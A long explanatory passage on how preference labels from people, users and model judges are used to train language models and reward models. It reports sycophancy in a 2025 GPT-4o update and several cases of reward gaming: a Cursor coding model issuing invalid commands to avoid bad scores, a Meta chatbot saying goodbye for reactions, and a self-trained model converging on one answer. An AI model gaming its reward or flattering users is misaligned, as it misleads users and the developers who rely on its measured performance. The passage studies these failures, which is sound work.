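Comparisons don't record absolute quality, so NVIDIA let its annotators reject both answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, says comparisons also tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers, and recommends collecting several kinds of feedback together.

Ratings record how good each answer is but miss small differences between answers. The HelpSteer2 annotators both rated and compared answers, and their comparisons correlated strongly (0.90) with the differences in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Even so, a reward model trained only to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, slightly above the best result in the table. Training that model further on graded comparisons raised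 its score to 93.7%.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click, but the user sees no alternative answer. A thumbs-down doesn't show what would have been better, and a user who gives no rating may have been satisfied, been indifferent or already left.

Written feedback can explain what is wrong with an output. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested training on such feedback, using a strong model, Claude Opus 4.1, in place of a human expert. Claude critiqued and scored short stories written by a smaller model. The researchers then trained a small grader to reproduce the critiques and used the grader to train the story writer. The writer improved about 80% as much as it did when trained directly on Claude's scores, with up to 20 times fewer judgments from Claude. A grader trained only on the scores became unreliable sooner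 as the writer learned to get high scores from it.

The HelpSteer2 justifications were less useful. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict reached 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for one trained only to name the winner. The difference from Ye and Benton's result may come from the length of the feedback or from the test. RewardBench uses fixed answers, whereas Ye and Benton's grader judged a writer that was adapting to it. Neither result shows whether written feedback is worth the extra time it takes people to produce.

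### How often annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = 1 - D_{\text{observed}}/D_{\text{chance}}$, where $D$ is the amount of disagreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weighted version, used for graded verdicts, counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

HelpSteer3 reached a weighted kappa of 0.890, close to perfect agreement, after the researchers kept only the three verdicts per pair that agreed most and removed pairs on which those three were still more than two points apart. The same filtering raised HelpSteer2-Preference from a raw 0.489 to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878.

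This filter can't remove any pair that five people have graded, even if they graded at random. At least three of the five must favour the same answer, and grades on the same side (1, 2 and 3, or their negatives) are never more than two points apart. So 0.890 measures how consistent the remaining labels are, but it is little evidence of how often people agree.

Unfiltered figures are much lower. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, report 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and 0.389 for preferences inferred from the original HelpSteer2 ratings. In 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favoured opposite answers and at least one expressed more than a slight preference. The researchers then examined samples of these pairs by hand to find out why the annotators disagreed, allowing for several causes per pair.

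| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

MultiPref annotators also disagreed about refusals. Deciding what caused the annotators' disagreements is a matter of judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

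One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One model replied in 356 words and another in 53. Neither length is wrong, and a majority vote records only what most of a handful of annotators happened to like. Yet reward models trained on such votes predicted about as clear a winner on divisive pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every individual vote didn't solve this. (Methods that represent disagreement explicitly come later, with preferences that do not form a single ranking.)

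Disagreement among judges matters less for training than for testing. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of chatbot replies. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen vote per pair did as well as one trained only on unanimous pairs, with 71.0% and 70.9% accuracy when tested on unanimous pairs. The untrained baseline scored 66.8%. But when tested on single random votes, all three models scored between 59% and 60.2%, so the improvement almost disappeared. A developer with a fixed budget could reasonably buy one vote per pair for training and several per pair for a smaller test set.

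### Length and formatting

In two older datasets, appearance helped predict which answer won. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model to 50 features of the answers. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early collection, division into clear sections was among the features most strongly associated with winning. In SHP, which records the preferences of forum users, longer and more detailed answers did better. Sections and detail can be useful, so these associations don't show how much of the preference is a bias. They are also compatible with the disagreements about detail that Zhang and colleagues found, because annotators can favour longer answers on average while many individuals prefer shorter ones.

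NVIDIA tried to limit the effect of length by telling annotators that it should not normally affect their verdict, and that they should slightly prefer the shorter answer if two seemed tied. This replaces a bias toward longer answers with a smaller bias toward shorter ones. The rule is sensible, but the dataset doesn't show how annotators would have voted without it.

The evidence for statistical controls is more direct, because a program can count words and emojis. Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model couldn't rely on either. Average reply length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens over 15 versions of the chatbot.

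Emojis were harder to control. Their use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team moderated it by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed every emoji before the reward model scored a reply. The average count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team also cleaned the prompts.

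The order of the answers can also affect which one people prefer. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, though stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers. Randomising the order prevents such bias from consistently favouring one model.

### Flattery and confident errors

Flattery is harder to measure automatically than word count. Lambert defines *sycophancy* as agreeing too much with users or flattering them, even at the expense of truth, and notes that it reflects human weaknesses that annotation instructions often don't cover. NVIDIA's instructions cover part of the problem by saying that an answer that corrects a false premise should generally beat one that accepts it. Another proposal, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, is to have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, since people may be more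 easily flattered by replies to their own words. Lambert lists this as an open question, and it would be awkward in live conversations, where the person chatting has to choose an answer before the next message.

Confident errors are worse in one respect, because they can lead annotators to agree. The errors in the table above divided the annotators, and the researchers could spot them. If every annotator believes a false statement, the vote is unanimous and the pair looks like excellent data.

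NVIDIA's remedies were fact-checking and expert annotators. Annotators of science and engineering prompts needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed experience as software engineers. Reward models trained on the resulting dataset, HelpSteer3, scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two difficult benchmarks. Expertise may have contributed, but the dataset was also more varied than its predecessor and more than four times the size. Agreement between annotators, measured by filtered kappa, was practically the same for science (0.894), code (0.897) and general prompts (0.896), and it couldn't have shown whether expertise helped. Statistical correction is of little use here because it needs a measurable sign of the error.

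### Users as judges

Users judge answers to their own questions, and they far outnumber any paid workforce. Some products show a user two answers and ask which is better. Lambert gives an example from ChatGPT in which the two answers were nearly identical, so OpenAI would have learned very little from the choice. An *A/B test* instead randomly assigns users to one of two models and compares how the groups behave.

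Users' preferences and their decisions to switch models can influence a product without changing the main model's weights. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router that chose which model answered a ChatGPT user learned continuously from signals that included both. Training the main model on users' reactions has larger effects, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

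On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the fuller of the company's two accounts. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

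The update had passed through the usual reviews:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model before release. Some said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** suggested that the small group of users who tried the model liked it.

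OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease outweighed the good numbers. It released the model, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. They tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so part of the test measured the same reaction that the new signal rewarded. A model that had learned to flatter people for thumbs-up would do well on that part.

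By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI quickly reduced the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over the model's personality. In the later account, it committed to treating behaviour problems, including those of personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates.

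Later figures suggest that measuring the problem helped. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had said in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process, but its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, includes a new test for emotional reliance. These are the company's own measurements, and they don't show which of its changes reduced sycophancy.

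### Retraining on reactions

Meta has published the kind of controlled measurement that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one reply in 1,000 gets one. They combined this prediction with scores for helpfulness and safety, kept the weights of those two scores at 0.7 and 0.3, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

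| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent even though one person may send many.

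The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Before this training, the Love predictor's scores for ten models correlated at 0.95 with the reactions those models received. None of those models had been trained to raise its scores, so the correlation shows only that the predictor could compare ordinary models, which is easier than guiding training.

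Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, and they often gave one at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. The rate of thumbs-up ratings also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the activity. The team therefore used predicted user reactions only to help select examples for imitation and relied mainly on paid annotators' preferences for reinforcement learning.

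With that arrangement, seven of the eight versions released after launch improved engagement in seven-day A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the chatbots) and 19.4% in depth (how much active users used them). These are commercial measures, and more use doesn't necessarily mean people were better off.

Programming tools can record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, which is a closer measure of success. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) illustrates the reward used to train it with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so making one is better than staying silent only when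 $p$ exceeds 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Cursor also retrains Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks, as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that its edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often in A/B tests and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because users are trying to get something done. This argument is more convincing for code than for conversation, because a programmer will often discover that an edit doesn't work, while someone who has been flattered may never realize it.

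Even so, Composer found two loopholes. The team had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. The team then began counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It ended up asking too many questions, unlike Meta's chatbot, which had learned to ask too few. Its editing rate fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

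## Models and automatic checks as judges

Human verdicts are expensive and slow to collect, so developers often use a language model to compare the candidates or a program to check them. Lambert observes that many teams new to preference training collect no human comparisons. Developers use a model judge's verdicts, known as *AI feedback*, in the same kinds of training as human verdicts, but the two contain different errors.

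### From a prompt to a preference

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement. The judging prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the two numbered answers, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=", which the model would naturally continue with "1" or "2". The software reads the probability the model gives each of those two tokens and rescales them to add up to 1. A result of 0.6 and 0.4 shows how sure the judge was, which a one-word verdict would not.

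Many model judges favour either the first or the second answer because of its position. Suppose a judge gives the valve answer 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 0.6 and cancels most of the effect of position. Lee and colleagues judged every pair in both orders, which takes twice as much computation.

The judge can also reason before it decides. It first writes an explanation of which answer is better, and the software then adds that explanation to the prompt and reads the two probabilities. When judging summaries, reasoning and more detailed instructions together raised agreement with human choices from 76.1% to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

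Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with an estimate that people agree on 73% to 77% of the pairs in the same dataset. This comparison favors the model, because they tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident.

### Constitutional AI

AI feedback of this kind dates from December 2022, when Anthropic published its method for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained on human comparisons to be helpful, but not to be harmless. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

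In the first stage, the model answered a prompt designed to provoke harmful output, criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. It did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of them written by a model. The researchers then trained a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, skipping them and asking directly for a revision made little difference.

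In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model chose between them using a randomly selected principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on 135,296 comparisons in which people had judged helpfulness, then used it to train the policy.

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict assigns a probability close to 1 to the answer it has just argued for. The policy behaved better when the researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% verdict implies a score gap of 4.6 and a 60% verdict a gap of only 0.41, so the limit stops the reward model from learning extreme differences. Averaging the judge's probabilities over five separate explanations also improved accuracy slightly, whereas Lee and colleagues found that it reduced agreement with people.

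Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones. The human labels came from an earlier period, when the instructions did not discourage evasion and workers often rewarded it. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of using a model as judge from the effect of changing the instructions. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and told people who sent harmful prompts that "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

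### The same training with human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues compared the two more directly by training small PaLM 2 policies in the same way on either human labels or labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the untrained baseline 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the policy trained on human labels. When people compared the two trained policies with each other, they preferred each about equally often. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either.

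Less accurate judges were surprisingly useful. The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on 78.0% of summary pairs, and the smallest on 62.7%. Yet the policy trained on the smallest model's labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, which is not significantly different from 71%. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while consistent biases do not, so a judge's agreement rate is only a rough guide to its value for training. (In another of their tests, with two policies, the one trained on more accurate labels did win significantly more often.)

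They also tried training without a reward model. The judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the software averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the reward-model version 60% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model that training started from, and people still preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time.

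### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, turned this into a repeated loop:

1. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging.
2. A separate model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
3. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
4. The same model scored every answer out of 5, three times, and the software averaged the scores.
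5. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, dropped ties, trained the next version on the pairs with DPO, and returned to step 2.

The judging prompt awards an answer one point for each of five standards it meets, from basic relevance to expert quality. Before the model had any training in judging, its scores matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on 26.6% with a prompt that asked it to choose among five descriptions of quality.

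| | After step 1 | After one self-graded round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Score out of 10 for maths, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Score out of 10 for other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The judging improved by 3 points even though the researchers added no further examples of it. This was much less than the 13.6 points gained from the original judging examples, which they had checked against human rankings. The answers more than doubled in length, and the win rates do not correct for this. The researchers themselves also preferred the later versions in a blind test on 50 prompts.

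### Training the judge, and why gains slow

A judge that barely improves may soon be too weak to assess the policy's answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses this by giving the same model a third role, in which it compares two of its own written judgments of an answer and picks the one it rates more accurate. DPO then trains the model on pairs of judgments as well as pairs of answers. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without this extra training.

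| Round | Answers only | Answers and judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Better judging probably doesn't explain the final lead. The researchers trained the judging skill only in the first two rounds, and most of the lead appeared in the fourth. By then, when the models picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the judge-trained model 64.5% of the time and with the other model 64.4% of the time.

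The judge training also deteriorated quickly. When comparing two judgments with different scores, the model preferred the more generous one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average score it awarded rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, identify another limit. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve too. Over four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between winners' and losers' GPT-4o mini quality scores shrank ninefold. When winner and loser are nearly alike, DPO's adjustments to their probabilities mostly cancel. The length-corrected win rate rose from 8.7% to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%, while the Arena-Hard score peaked in the third round.

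Their solution takes losers from the original model whenever its worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. This change alone raised the final win rate to 25.7%, and also taking winners from a temporary model trained one step ahead raised it to 27.9%. They acknowledge that the method fails if ordinary self-rewarding produces no improvement. Replacing the self-judge with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge helped both versions, while a 6-billion-parameter one made little difference, so self-grading had no advantage here beyond convenience.

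### Judges trained to reason

The judges described so far explained their verdicts because they were prompted to or had learned to from examples. In 2025 several groups trained judges with reinforcement learning, rewarding the final verdict and leaving the model to find its own reasoning. *JudgeLRM* (2025), for example, prompts the judge to think step by step, then score both answers from 1 to 10, and to avoid bias from order, length or style.

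This training needs pairs with a known winner. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 such pairs without human annotators. For mathematics, the loser was an answer that reached the wrong result. For everyday requests, a model distorted the request and answered the distorted version, which the researchers assumed was a worse reply to the original. To discourage position bias, they used a reward that the judge earned only if it picked the winner with the two answers shown in both orders.

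| Judge | Human preferences | Correctness | Correct in both orders (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 56.4% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| The same after J1 training | 60.3% | 59.2% | 42.0% |
| Llama 70B | 65.9% | 65.7% | 48.6% |
| The same after J1 training | 66.3% | 72.9% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 68.0% | 76.5% | 68.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%, 50% and 25%. For the 70B model, training added 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on predicting which answer people preferred. A conventional 27-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers without reasoning, reached 68.3% on human preferences. Reasoning helps a judge find mistakes, but not predict which of two sound answers a particular person will like.

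Reasoning also lets a developer make a judge more accurate by using more computing time. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports gains from longer reasoning and from running several judgments in parallel. In J1, a vote among 32 verdicts added at most about 2 points to overall accuracy.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* divides a judgment into small questions that a model can answer yes or no. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, with positive weights for things the answer should do and negative weights for things it should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to combine the verdicts:

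$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if not. For the dripping tap, a rubric might assign a weight of 5 to explaining how to stop the water, 3 to suggesting how to deaden the noise, and −2 to telling an untrained reader to dismantle the tap. The valve answer scores 0.7, the sponge answer 0.5 and the washer answer 0.2. An empty reply would also score 0.2, since it doesn't tell the reader to dismantle the tap. A policy that searches for high scores can exploit such gaps, and the rubric measures quality only to the extent that its author foresaw what answers might contain.

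An automatic correctness check is a rubric with one criterion, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out. Rubrics extend training to questions with no single right answer, and they can also supplement a check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise a mathematical solution for faulty steps even if its final answer would pass a check. It also cites a study in which using checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

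Many rubric systems score each answer by itself. *Open Rubric System* (2026) instead has the judge compare two answers, using criteria adapted to the case and governed by a general rubric.

### Pairs without a matter of taste

For some tasks, a developer can form pairs without asking anyone which answer they prefer. In mathematics, the winner can be a correct answer and the loser an incorrect one. Lambert describes another method for instructions with a checkable condition, such as a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A model writes one poem from the full request and another from the request without the condition. The developer then trains on both poems as replies to the full request, with the first as the winner.

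These pairs are reliable only if the check covers what matters. A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, and a poem can satisfy a rule about the letter "g" and still be dull. Each pair also requires a right answer and a wrong one. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts include both only 34% of the time, compared with 99% if it solves the problem half the time. The hardest problems therefore supply the fewest pairs, even though the policy has the most to learn from them.

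*Self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN, 2024) needs no judge or automatic check because the winner is always a human-written answer and the loser is always the policy's own latest answer to the same prompt. Training widens the difference in probability between the two, and the new policy then generates the next set of losers. This assumes that the human answer is always better, but *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this may not be true. Yuan and colleagues note that SPIN also needs a human answer for every prompt and can't exceed human quality. If the policy's answers became indistinguishable from human ones, it would have nothing left to learn from the comparisons.

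SPIN did poorly when Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. The model started with a length-corrected win rate of 8.7% and scored between 5.0% and 8.9% over four rounds of SPIN, while self-rewarding reached 19.9%. They ran SPIN as a baseline for their own method and may not have used its best settings. Even with better settings, though, a fixed set of reference answers would probably help less once the starting model had trained on similar material.

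Xu and colleagues avoid judging in another way, by asking the policy for a reply worth 10 out of 10 and then for one worth less, and treating the first as the winner. The lower target rises from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds to make the two replies harder to tell apart. The method assumes that a model can produce quality on request, rather than that it can recognise it.

### Is judging easier than generating?

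Most of these methods depend on a *generation-verification gap*: a model recognises a good answer more reliably than it produces one. Mathematics often has such a gap, since checking a solution can take much less work than finding it. However, Xu and colleagues cite evidence that language models are not reliably better at telling good answers from bad than at generating them. When Xu and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model grade answers to about 60,000 prompts using Yuan and colleagues' grading prompt, it gave more than 80% of the answers the same score, 4 out of 5, which left few preferences to learn from.

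Model size is part of the explanation. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model frequently made correct solutions incorrect during self-correction. A 4-billion-parameter model taught itself to do better on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight without the answers. Other studies cited in the paper did improve models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, so there is no single size threshold. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the gap depends on problem difficulty and the abilities of both the generator and the judge.

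Yuan and colleagues' model gained least in mathematics and reasoning. To address this, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a solution.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The software took the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every solution that reached it. With two of three training sets, this matched the peak performance of training on the true answers. With the third and hardest, accuracy on new problems rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, and unanimous answers earn the highest possible reward even when they are wrong. A small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop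 training.

The mathematics of the ideal update suggests why self-judgment works at first. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which a model's grade for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. Using the current policy as the reference, the formula for the ideal update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

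With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the valve, sponge and washer answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the valve answer rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two. If the sponge answer had started as the most likely, it would have risen in the same way. In this version, self-training makes a model give the answer it already favours more consistently, which helps when that answer is usually right, but it adds no new information. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also reports that self-improvement levels off, possibly because the answers converge.

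### Position, length and a model's own outputs

Training can make position bias worse. In the meta-rewarding experiment, the model chose the first of two judgments 44% of the time in the first round and 68% in the second. When the two judgments gave the same score, the figure rose from 48% to 88%. This happened even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders and weighted the results to compensate. They blame this bias for the fact that the model stopped improving as a judge.

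A simple rule works better against length bias. Those researchers chose the shortest of the answers scoring near the top as the winner and the longest of those near the bottom as the loser. In the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding, applying this rule strongly cut average length from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The raw win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, but the length-corrected rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%. Length had evidently raised the raw win rate, because the automatic judge that scores the benchmark also favors longer answers.

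Models also tend to favour their own outputs when they revise their work, according to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. This bias should matter less when both candidates come from the model that judges them. It is a serious problem when a judge compares its own answers with those of people or other models, or when a developer uses closely related models to train a policy and to test it. Almost all the win rates in the tables above come from GPT-4 or a related model, so they measure these models' preferences.

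### What cheaper labels cost

In 2023 Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Fatigue doesn't affect a model judge, and a developer who changes the rules can relabel a whole dataset without hiring anyone. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic argue that outsiders can read a list of principles, whereas nobody can absorb tens of thousands of individual votes. That openness is useful, but a list doesn't show how the judge will apply it, and the researchers say they chose their first principles in an ad hoc way.

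The main danger is that a single judge repeats the same mistake in every label. Human annotators disagree about detail and format, which at least shows that those questions are open. A model judge can hide this by applying one preference consistently. Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify a judge's biases, and recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

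In their experiments, a mixture of human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone. Lambert notes that leading developers don't publish the proportions of human and AI labels for their latest models, so the balance they use is largely unknown.

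## Training through a reward model

Most developers train a reward model on the judge's verdicts, then use its scores to train the policy. Those scores have to stay accurate as the policy's answers change.

### Building the scorer

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues made this change to a copy of GPT-3 that they had already trained to imitate human-written answers. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, because this saved computation and because the largest reward models could be unstable in training.

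The network reads a prompt $x$ and one answer $y$, and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. For a comparison with winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the judge's choice. It is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the winner leads by 1, and 1.31 if the winner trails by 1. The gradient that pushes the two scores apart has a magnitude of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.73 in these cases. It shrinks toward zero as the winner's lead grows, so a pair that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little further effect.

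The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because the same answer could appear in up to eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. The reward model then processes each answer once instead of up to eight times, which also saves computation.

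The loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change it. A score of 2 for an answer about a dripping tap and 1 for a poem therefore doesn't show that the tap answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, which sets the overall level but doesn't remove the offsets between prompts.

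These offsets don't affect the ideal update, because adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies their weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The spread of the scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A penalty that suits one reward model may therefore be too weak for another.

### Accurate scorers that teach badly

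A reward model is usually tested by its accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer the judge preferred. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out group and 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller would.

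Public benchmarks measure reward models' accuracy on a common set of answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them. The paper also tests whether a high score predicts useful results.

A reward model's benchmark score predicted how well it chose among finished answers. Researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from the same policy, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result on these tests was 0.87.

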